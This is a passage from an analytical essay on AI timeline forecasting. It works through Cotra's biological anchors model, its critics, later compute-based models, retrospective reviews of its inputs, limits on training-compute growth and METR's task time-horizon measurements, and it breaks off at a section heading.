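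The model assumes that spending on the largest training run rises very quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra based this ceiling on projects such as the Manhattan Project. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how the model calculates a date. In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the requirement halves every three years from 2020, it has fallen from 3 × 10^34 to about 9 × 10^33 FLOP by 2025, which is still 24 million times the supply. The ratio of supply to requirement must therefore double 24.5 times. Each year, cheaper computing contributes 0.4 of a doubling, higher spending 0.5 and better methods 0.33, or 1.23 in total. Supply would then meet the requirement after 20 years, around the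 end of 2044.

But spending can't keep doubling for that long. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows 3% a year, spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP in 2042, at about $400 billion. The computing power required is then still about eight times the available supply, a gap of three doublings. After that, spending grows only 3% a year, so the gap shrinks by 0.78 of a doubling a year and takes four years to close.

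| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | Supply, FLOP | Requirement, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2042 | $360 billion | 4 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2047 | $470 billion | 2 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^31 |

Supply passes the requirement during 2046. If methods improve fast enough to halve the requirement every two years, the date is about 2042. The slowdown in spending delays the date for the medium-horizon anchor by only a year and a half, but the delay is longer for larger requirements. The same calculation for the long-horizon anchor gives 2054 if spending keeps doubling and 2061 if it hits the ceiling.

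These dates are for each anchor's median, so in 2046 the medium-horizon anchor contributes half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points, to the overall chance. The full model adds up the contributions from every anchor for each year. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on the same blog, describes that date as no longer plausible.

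The curve flattens late in the century more because of the model's assumptions than because of AI itself. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, the assumed gains from better methods end after about 45 years and those from cheaper computing after about 50, which leaves only economic growth. The evolution anchor reaches a 50% chance only around 2090 and then stays there. Even if the other five anchors had all reached 100% by 2100, they would contribute 80 percentage points and evolution another 5, so the model's total could not exceed about 85%.

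Cotra thought the curve overstated the chance of a very early arrival, because regulation or some other obstacle could delay it even when the compute was affordable. She also thought the curve understated the chance of arrival late in the century, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

### Is the range too wide to be informative?

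In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett called the report the most useful he had seen on the subject but doubted that it should make anyone much less uncertain about when AI will arrive. The report gives non-negligible probability to compute requirements anywhere from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Before 2020, Barnett thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he thought much the same after reading the report.

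The error rule supports him. At the rates in the worked example, a range of twenty orders of magnitude in the requirement becomes a range of 54 years in the arrival date while spending is still doubling every two years, and 86 years once spending has reached the ceiling. A forecaster who starts with a range of 90 years therefore learns very little about the date from knowing only that the requirement lies somewhere within those twenty orders of magnitude.

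Barnett also argued that the published dates should be even more spread out. Cotra gave a full distribution for the requirement but used single numbers for the trends in prices, methods and spending, so the final curve leaves out any uncertainty about those trends. He thought her price trend in particular was too optimistic. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, while one analysis had found that it halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade. She chose the faster rate partly because the older, faster trend had lasted much longer. Barnett thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

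Barnett's slower price trend would modestly delay the dates in the worked example, from 2046 to 2050 for the medium horizon and from 2061 to 2068 for the long horizon. Uncertainty about all three trends at once would widen the curve more, and in both directions. One reader replied to Barnett that more uncertainty should therefore raise the chance of both transformative AI by 2030 and a very late arrival. The same reader suspected that computing for large AI training runs was getting cheaper faster than computing in general, because of specialised chips.

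Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the model more generally in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks, and he accepted that compute was probably not the only obstacle. But he valued the model for showing which probabilities are hard to justify. On its assumptions, developers could afford extremely large training runs by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He argued that anyone who gives transformative AI less than a 25% chance by then needs to explain what else would hold it back.

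His own estimates were at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75% for 2060, and from a third to 90% for 2100. These ranges are so wide that Barnett could have held his view of 10 to 100 years and stayed within them. They do exclude the view that AI is centuries away. Barnett agreed that the report was a useful rebuttal of that view, but he didn't know many people who held it.

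The late limit is also the most vulnerable to Barnett's objection about prices. Karnofsky relied on the projection that by 2100 developers could afford as much computing as all animals in history have done. Barnett pointed out that under the conservative settings in Cotra's own report, developers don't get very close to that amount. So the model gives a decent argument against dismissing transformative AI this century, and a weaker one for being nearly sure of it.

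### What did later models change?

Cotra's model assumes that AI has no effect on its own development, so prices fall and methods improve at the same pace whether existing systems are useless or can do most of a researcher's job. In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in a model where AI takes over work gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least effective compute. His best guess was that a system able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

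Along the way, AI takes over some tasks in chip design and software research. More research then gets done, so computing becomes cheaper and methods improve sooner. This raises effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Useful systems also attract investment. But research still has to wait for the tasks only people can do, so automating half the tasks doesn't simply double the speed.

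The size of the effect depends on how early the feedback starts. At the worked example's rate of 1.23 doublings a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes nearly eleven years to cross, or about five and a half if AI's help doubles the pace throughout. Davidson's median for full automation was about 2043, roughly nine years earlier than Cotra's median for transformative AI. The model depends on an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and METR's wide range for Anthropic suggests that this speedup is still very uncertain.

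Barnett also tried to improve the other half of the calculation, the compute requirement. In 2023, he and Tamay Besiroglu, at the research institute Epoch, published the "Direct Approach", which estimates this requirement without using biology. It starts from scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that predict how a language model's errors decline as its training compute grows. Some error always remains, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next. The rest, called the reducible error, measures how far the model's writing still differs from human writing.

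Each word of a text gives a judge a little evidence about whether a person or a model wrote it. The smaller the model's reducible error, the less evidence each word provides and the more words the judge needs. If a perfect judge needs 1,000 words to tell, halving the reducible error raises that to 2,000. The argument is that once a model's text is indistinguishable from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper, the model can do the intellectual work of writing one. Real judges are imperfect, so the Direct Approach includes a correction that allows a larger reducible error.

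A task ten times as long needs ten times the compute in Cotra's formula, whereas in the Direct Approach it needs a tenfold reduction in the reducible error. Under the scaling law DeepMind fitted in 2022, halving that error takes roughly 90 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3 million times. The Direct Approach's estimate is best read as an upper limit, since a model could do excellent research without writing exactly as a human researcher would. It also extends a fitted curve far beyond the largest training run anyone had carried out.

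The Direct Approach still left a lot of uncertainty. In a discussion of his essay from the same year, *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett centred his estimate of the requirement on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. That implies an 80% interval of seven to eight orders of magnitude, much narrower than the spread he had criticised. Another participant compared his forecast with a run of Davidson's model on aggressive settings, which used a median requirement of 10^31. Barnett gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030, while the aggressive run gave 28% and a median of late 2033 for full automation. The tenfold difference in the requirement explains little of that gap, and much of the disagreement was presumably about how fast AI would speed up its own development.

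In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, a model that also replaces the fixed spending path Cotra had assumed for the largest buyer. In GATE, investors use the expected returns from automation to decide how much of the economy's output to put into chips, research and ordinary capital, and how much to leave for people to consume. More effective compute automates more tasks, automation raises output, and higher output pays for more compute.

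Investors in such a model see the potential profits from automation much more clearly than real investors do, so they tend to invest far more than anyone has so far. Epoch AI therefore offers GATE as a way to explore scenarios rather than as a forecast. Users can change its settings, including the effective compute needed to automate every task, which they have to supply themselves.

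## How has the biological anchors forecast held up?

Cotra's median arrival date was about 2050, so it is too early to judge. Her inputs are easier to judge because several years of data are now available. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox put data from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used that comparison to review both forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He concluded that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except the speed of algorithmic progress, and that this error alone was enough to make her date wrong. Cotra had already moved her estimate to about 2040 by 2022.

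Alexander is mostly right about the inputs, but he makes the correction to the date look simpler than it was.

### Input by input

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. A comment under Crox's post cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year. If that was typical of the largest runs, her forecast was 2.5 times too high, a small error for a five-year forecast of something growing so fast. But she forecast that spending would grow only 1.4-fold a year from 2025 on, while the trend Crox takes from Epoch's data is about 2.5-fold a year.

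Cotra's assumption about computing prices has held up well. She assumed that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, which means a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computing each year. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* reports the same figure from Epoch, and Crox gives a range of 1.35 to 1.6. The data so far contradict Barnett, who thought her price trend was too optimistic.

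Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs. A developer who runs the same chips for six months instead of three gets twice the compute without buying more, so leaving this out made both forecasts a little too slow.

The largest miss was on algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, an efficiency gain of 26% to 41% a year. Davidson assumed about 30%. Epoch estimates 200%, which means the same result takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier.

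| Growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3-fold | very slow | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | left out | left out | rising |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | about 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.3- to 2.6-fold | about 2.5-fold | 11- to 12-fold |

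The two reviewers differ slightly on how fast effective compute has grown. Crox estimates about 12-fold a year, while Alexander estimates 10.7-fold, based on 3.6-fold growth in actual compute and threefold progress in methods. Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. That looks like a slip, because 3.6 is his figure for the growth in actual compute alone, and it doesn't match what either Cotra or Davidson assumed.

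The slip matters when the gap is large. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor calls for roughly 10^35, which is twelve orders of magnitude more. At a steady rate g, the wait is 12 / log(g):

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Davidson's assumption, and close to Cotra's) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (what Alexander says they expected) | 22 | 2042 |
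| 10.7-fold (what Alexander says happened) | 12 | 2032 |

The first row lands on Cotra's published median, and the second misses it by eight years.

The share of the shortfall that came from algorithmic progress depends on the model and the period. It was about half for Davidson. Effective compute grew nearly five times as fast as he assumed, with algorithmic progress accounting for a factor of 2.3 and faster growth in actual compute for a factor of about two. Cotra's forecast of actual compute was much better at first. She expected $1 billion to buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which implies roughly fivefold growth a year from GPT-3 and is slightly too fast if anything. Alexander's diagnosis therefore fits her forecast well up to 2025. After that, she expected growth in actual compute to drop below twofold a year, so her forecast will also underestimate actual compute if the boom continues.

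### Where does 2030 come from?

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch's numbers. But when Crox ran the online version of the model, Epoch's growth rates alone moved full automation only from around 2040, on the original settings, to late 2034. To get an earlier date, Crox also lowered the requirement from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32. That change alone gives 2032, and both together give late 2028. The 2030 figure is Crox's average over several scenarios he worked out separately, which range from 2026 to 2035. In most of them, growth slows as training becomes more expensive.

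He based the lower requirement on existing AI systems. Davidson's model assumes that an AI able to do every task needs about a million times the effective compute of one that can do 1% of them. Crox estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Under the model, an AI able to do every task would need about 200,000 times as much compute, or 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP.

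The 2.5% figure is the weak point. Crox cites a METR test in which the best models matched human researchers who had about four hours, and interviews in which researchers said early automation would come mostly through software engineering, but neither source gives a percentage of tasks. He admits the number is hard to ground in data and that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially. His conservative scenario assumes 1% and a longer climb from there to full automation, and it requires 10^35 effective FLOP.

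The model reaches 2030 only with both faster growth, which is based on rough measurements, and a lower requirement, which is based on a judgement. This also counts against Alexander's view that the choice of anchor hardly matters next to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. Crox cut the requirement by a factor of 5,000. At 2.5-fold growth, that cut brings the date forward by about nine years under the error rule and eight in the full model. The requirement seems unimportant only once the growth rate has been raised.

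Crox's central scenario, in which AI does a substantial share of research work in 2026 but barely speeds up progress overall, may already be too slow on this point. METR's rough estimate is that development at Anthropic was running at twice its former pace. If it is right, AI began to speed up progress substantially sooner than in the scenario.

### Why was Cotra's rate so low?

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. As Alexander recounts, her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the winning network of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. She also had a figure for commercial programs that solve optimisation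 problems, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades. A colleague's summary of an older study of six fields suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

She then slowed the rate, partly because no benchmark existed for a transformative model and partly because such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Cotra's cautious adjustment explains about half of the error. At the steady rates from the worked example, where actual compute grows by 0.9 of a doubling a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 32 years if methods double in efficiency every three years. Using the unadjusted 16-month figure would have cut that to 24 years. Threefold progress a year cuts it to 16, so the other eight years of error come from the evidence she started with.

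Later research may explain why the evidence was so far off. According to Alexander, it found that the speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By the time Hernandez and Brown measured progress, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the compute savings. Much more remained to be found at the frontier. If this explanation is right, the savings for any one level of performance, including today's, should eventually run out. But developers keep moving on to harder tasks, so progress at the frontier could stay fast for a long time.

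Cotra also limited the total gain from better methods, which for the medium-horizon anchor could cut the compute requirement a thousandfold at most. At threefold progress a year, methods would reach that limit in a little over six years, during 2026. If actual compute then kept growing 3.6-fold a year and methods stopped improving, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 16 years to close instead of 12, and the date would be 2036. A forecast that corrects her rate of progress therefore also depends on whether it keeps her limit.

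### How fast do methods improve?

The corrected rate is also uncertain. Crox lists problems that Epoch acknowledges with its threefold estimate: the data points are few and come from different tests, and nobody can separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. He uses 1.5-fold in his conservative scenario, but also thought tenfold was possible because OpenAI's models that reason at length before answering had improved so quickly. With actual compute growing 3.6-fold a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes over 16 years at the 1.5-fold rate and less than eight at the tenfold rate.

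Some estimates are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute later models need to reach the same performance may fall 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the figure depends mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. A more efficient model can match them with much less compute, which makes progress look faster than it is. Without those two, the commenter expected the same method to give something close to earlier estimates. The 60-fold rate also fits badly with Cotra's anchors, because it would have closed the gap of twelve orders of magnitude by about 2025.

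A more basic problem is that progress in methods may depend on growth in compute. The research group MIT FutureTech tested individual innovations for *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Most gave modest efficiency gains at any scale, less than tenfold in total. Most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. The transformer is a partial example, according to a note in Crox's post, since it beats older designs at the size of today's models but loses to them at small sizes.

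Cotra, Davidson and Crox's scenarios all calculate a year's growth in effective compute by multiplying a factor for actual compute by another for methods. If the MIT group is right, the second factor depends partly on the first. A slowdown in spending would then reduce both, because some efficiency gains appear only at larger scales. The finding may also help explain the low rate in Cotra's source. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach a fixed and fairly modest target, and innovations that help only in huge training runs would hardly show up in that measure.

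Even the split between compute growth and algorithmic progress depends partly on how engineering work is counted. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of engineers who keep chips busy. As chips get faster and training spreads over more of them, engineers must keep inventing new methods just to use the same share of the chips' peak speed. An outsider sees an unchanged share and a larger training run, and records growth in compute but no algorithmic progress.

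### Is the brain the wrong place to start?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought the method was broken whatever numbers went into it. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but the second is much harder to quantify, and we know almost nothing about the third. He compared the problem to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict a date without knowing the current minimum.

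He also argued that the number of operations in a brain is a poor guide to the third quantity. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain makes up for its slowness by running an enormous number of neurons at once, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a thousand slow parallel ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse doesn't generally work, because many calculations need the result of one step before the next can begin. Brains are also noisy, and it takes many imprecise parts to do one precise sum. Yudkowsky was confident that someone who understood the problem well could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, though someone who didn't might need far more.

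Better growth rates can't settle this argument, since it concerns the requirement. The anchors do imply something that people can check, though, which is that transformative AI should become possible about when effective compute reaches the right one. Crox's 10^27 effective FLOP for late 2024 counts in units of 2022 methods. Two more years of threefold progress turn that into about 10^28 in the 2020 methods that Cotra used. If growth continued at 10.7-fold a year and methods had no limit, effective compute would reach each anchor's median as follows:

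| Anchor | Median requirement, FLOP | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | end of 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | late 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2037 |

Training compute has reached the level set by only one anchor, the lifetime anchor, and nothing like 30% economic growth has followed. This is mild evidence against an anchor that Cotra had already given a weight of only 5%. On these figures, the other anchors have not yet been tested, and testing them all would take more than another decade of growth in training compute.

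Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed, because METR finds that models can do tasks that take people hours and we still don't have AGI. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the time between feedback signals in training. A model might learn from feedback every few seconds and then do work that takes days, which is roughly the short-horizon anchor's assumption. Alexander also doubts that anyone needs a horizon of years. If the average employee at an AI company stays for less than a year, a chain of people with short horizons can evidently do valuable work. This comparison favors the AI a little, since employees who leave can hand over to colleagues who already know the project.

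### Did a new paradigm arrive?

Yudkowsky also expected a change of approach to make Cotra's measure useless, just as no amount of effort could have built an airliner from the ideas of 1900. Alexander finds no such change up to early 2026. He sees one relevant bend in the trends, around 2024, when developers began letting models compute longer before answering. This sped up growth in task time horizons, which Cotra wasn't forecasting, and he judges it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

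Critics of his review reply that this was the sort of thing Yudkowsky had warned about. Each earlier GPT generation had taken about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took no more than ten times as much as GPT-4, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than a larger training run. A defender of Cotra can answer that longer reasoning gives a large boost once and then gets more expensive, until it costs more than hiring a person. On that view it was worth a couple of years of progress, which is useful to know about but doesn't overturn a forecast that spans decades. That is far less than the revolution Yudkowsky had in mind, though nobody could have predicted the date of the advance from a compute trend.

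Yudkowsky's second argument has held up better. He thought that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, people looking for a faster approach would probably find one first. He therefore expected general AI earlier than Cotra did, whichever approach produced it. Most forecasters have since moved to earlier dates too, but because deep learning sped up, not because another approach replaced it.

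Critics also object to averaging the anchors. Alexander defends the stranger ones by noting, correctly, that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date as all six. Averaging reduces noise when the inputs are rough measurements of the same quantity, but the lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, so at least one must be wildly wrong. If the reasoning behind both is unsound, their errors cancel only by luck, which is no reason to trust the anchor in the middle. Alexander accepts that it may have been luck.

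Cotra's model is also easy to adjust. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that when her spreadsheet was new, he changed each input to what he thought more likely and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if one method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, people may be choosing inputs to suit a date they already believe. Kokotajlo says that playing with the model changed his mind. Probably some people do fit the inputs to their beliefs, and others change their beliefs after using the model. In the model's favour, Crox and Alexander could find the faulty input years later and say by how much it was wrong, which nobody can do with a hunch about 2050.

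### One or two inputs, each a single number

Nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, complained that Cotra's long report depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, someone can eventually afford even an absurdly large amount of it. Alexander quotes him as adding that she had "spent time on the wrong things" and had based her whole forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image recognition.

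His main example hasn't mattered so far, since prices have fallen about as fast as Cotra expected, but his general point has held up very well. Cotra gave most of her effort to the requirement, but raising growth from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold a year moves the date by 18 years, while a thousandfold error in the requirement moves it by about seven and a half at the slower rate. He didn't foresee which way the error would go. He offered the thin evidence on algorithmic progress as a reason to trust Cotra's dates less, and many readers would have taken that as a reason to expect AI later. The rate she assumed turned out to be too low, which makes the date earlier.

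Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she had assumed. Like Barnett, he thought that fixed growth rates made the model overconfident, and he added that the true rates can change over time.

The steady-rate calculation shows how much that leaves out. A forecaster in 2020 who kept Cotra's other rates but assumed algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold or threefold a year would have dated the medium-horizon anchor to 2051, 2044 or 2036 respectively. This 15-year range, most of it earlier than her median, doesn't include any uncertainty about the brain. Her published curve gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median forecast that Alexander describes as current. The data have supported Hobbhahn's criticism more clearly than any other, and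 it holds whatever date turns out to be right.

### Does agreeing with today's forecasts count?

Alexander takes some comfort that the corrected model's date of 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. The match is weak evidence, because Kokotajlo's forecasts have done a lot to shape those expectations, and he has said that his work builds on Cotra's framework. Crox had also seen the AI systems of 2024 before he settled on a requirement, as had everyone else revising a timeline that year.

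Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody knows whether 2030 is a better forecast than 2050. If it arrives in the early 2030s, Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress will have been the serious mistake that Alexander describes. If it arrives around 2050, she will have been right about the date despite that mistake, most likely because the compute required was far higher than she estimated or because growth in compute slowed.

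## Can computing power keep growing, and do newer forecasts still depend on it?

The corrected dates for Cotra's anchors assume that training compute will keep growing about as fast as it has. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits that growth into two parts. Better hardware has raised the computing power a dollar buys about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last ten years. Multiplied together, these rates give 3.75-fold growth a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs.

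Hardware contributes 0.6 doublings a year and spending contributes 1.3, so nearly 70% of the growth comes from spending. Moravec and Kurzweil fixed the budget at $1,000 in their later forecasts and relied on hardware alone. Growth driven mainly by spending is faster, but its limit is more obvious because no budget can outgrow the economy for long.

### How long can spending grow?

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. If the cost of the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year from that level in early 2025, it will reach 1% of American GDP, the ceiling Cotra chose, in 2032. Investors might spend more than that, but at the same growth rate the cost would reach 10% of GDP just two and a half years later.

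Developers face the cost of buying the chips sooner than that. If chips last four years and a training run takes three months, the run uses up a sixteenth of the chips' value, so a $400 million run needs $6.4 billion of chips. On the same trend, the chips for the largest run would cost 1% of GDP by 2029. A developer can use them for other work afterwards, but it then needs enough paying customers to keep the chips in use.

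If the energy efficiency of chips improves about as fast as their price-performance, the electric power that the largest training run needs grows as fast as spending, about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that fills a one-gigawatt site today would need nearly 100 gigawatts in five years, about a fifth of average electricity demand in the United States. Training across several sites makes it easier to find the power, but it doesn't reduce the total.

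In 2024 Epoch AI examined four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays inside very large networks of chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about ten thousand times the compute used for GPT-4, released in 2023, an increase that takes just under seven years at fourfold growth a year. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing, which was limited mainly by the capacity to package chips and make the fast memory they need. On this analysis the trend can last until about 2030, which fits the rough calculations above, but none of these figures gives much reason to expect it to last through the 2030s.

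The most recent inside view covers a much shorter period. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's development work for eleven weeks in 2026 and saw no evidence of serious obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They said they had no confidence in this conclusion and that their understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the review.

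### Why not just train for longer?

Longer training runs can also provide more compute, but only to a limited extent. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early to give the chips more time, or start later to use better chips, better methods and a bigger budget.

Suppose that the developer must keep the chips and methods it starts with, and that the effective compute available per month of training grows by a factor g each year. A run of L years ending on the chosen date then yields an amount proportional to L / g^L. This is largest when:

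**L = 1 / ln(g)**

Hardware, spending and algorithmic progress together give growth of about 11-fold a year, which makes the best length for a training run about five months. If spending stopped growing, growth would fall to 4.5-fold a year and the best length would rise to eight months. A slowdown would therefore encourage longer runs, but the gain would be a one-time factor of 1.6. Epoch AI made a similar argument in 2022 and expected runs to last no more than 14 to 15 months. Developers can make somewhat longer runs worthwhile by changing their methods partway through.

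### Does the largest run still make the best model?

Forecasters who use compute usually track the largest training run because they assume it produces the most capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025. Epoch AI found that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning than by making the initial training run larger. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again with the next generation.

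The extra training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for the initial training, multiplying it by ten increases the total compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase adds 82%, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. Developers can therefore make fast progress for a short time with little extra compute, but each further tenfold increase soon multiplies the total by nearly ten.

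This is one reason to expect progress to slow even if spending keeps growing. Toby Ord, the philosopher who recommends broad timelines, expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. Measurements so far suggest acceleration instead, though they mostly cover the years when reinforcement learning was still cheap to expand. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of the four measures.

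### How METR measures a time horizon

If training compute is a poor guide from one model to the next, a forecaster can instead extend a trend in AI ability. The most influential is METR's task time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases it on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out a particular kind of file from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests financial trades, takes eight hours.

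Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and the typical time of those who succeeded became the task's length. For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the length themselves. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted this curve to its results:

**p = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, which σ turns into 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On this curve, a model that completes 50% of five-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 20% of 25-hour tasks.

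The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. If the trend continues, the 50% horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The researchers trusted the growth rate of models' horizons more than the level, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. By the error rule, a tenfold mistake in the level shifts a forecast date by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at one doubling every 207 days.

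### Which growth rate?

The slope is less certain than it first seemed. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and measured the same models again. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. For the period since 2024, the estimate was only 89 days. Later estimates are about four months.

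Forecasts that extended the older trend soon looked too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied less than 20, but she added a little in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI careers and forecasts, says his March 2025 projections of what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026 were also too slow (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

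Yet the estimate that surprised Cotra was very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, they take over a year to grow that much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model can do nearly all of them, the estimated task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time depends on the few tasks it fails. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

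The choice of success rate now matters as well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

In the two months from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the headline 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. The difference may be noise, since the interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes. But someone who wanted to know when AI could work without close checking would have seen almost no progress.

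### Five hours of what?

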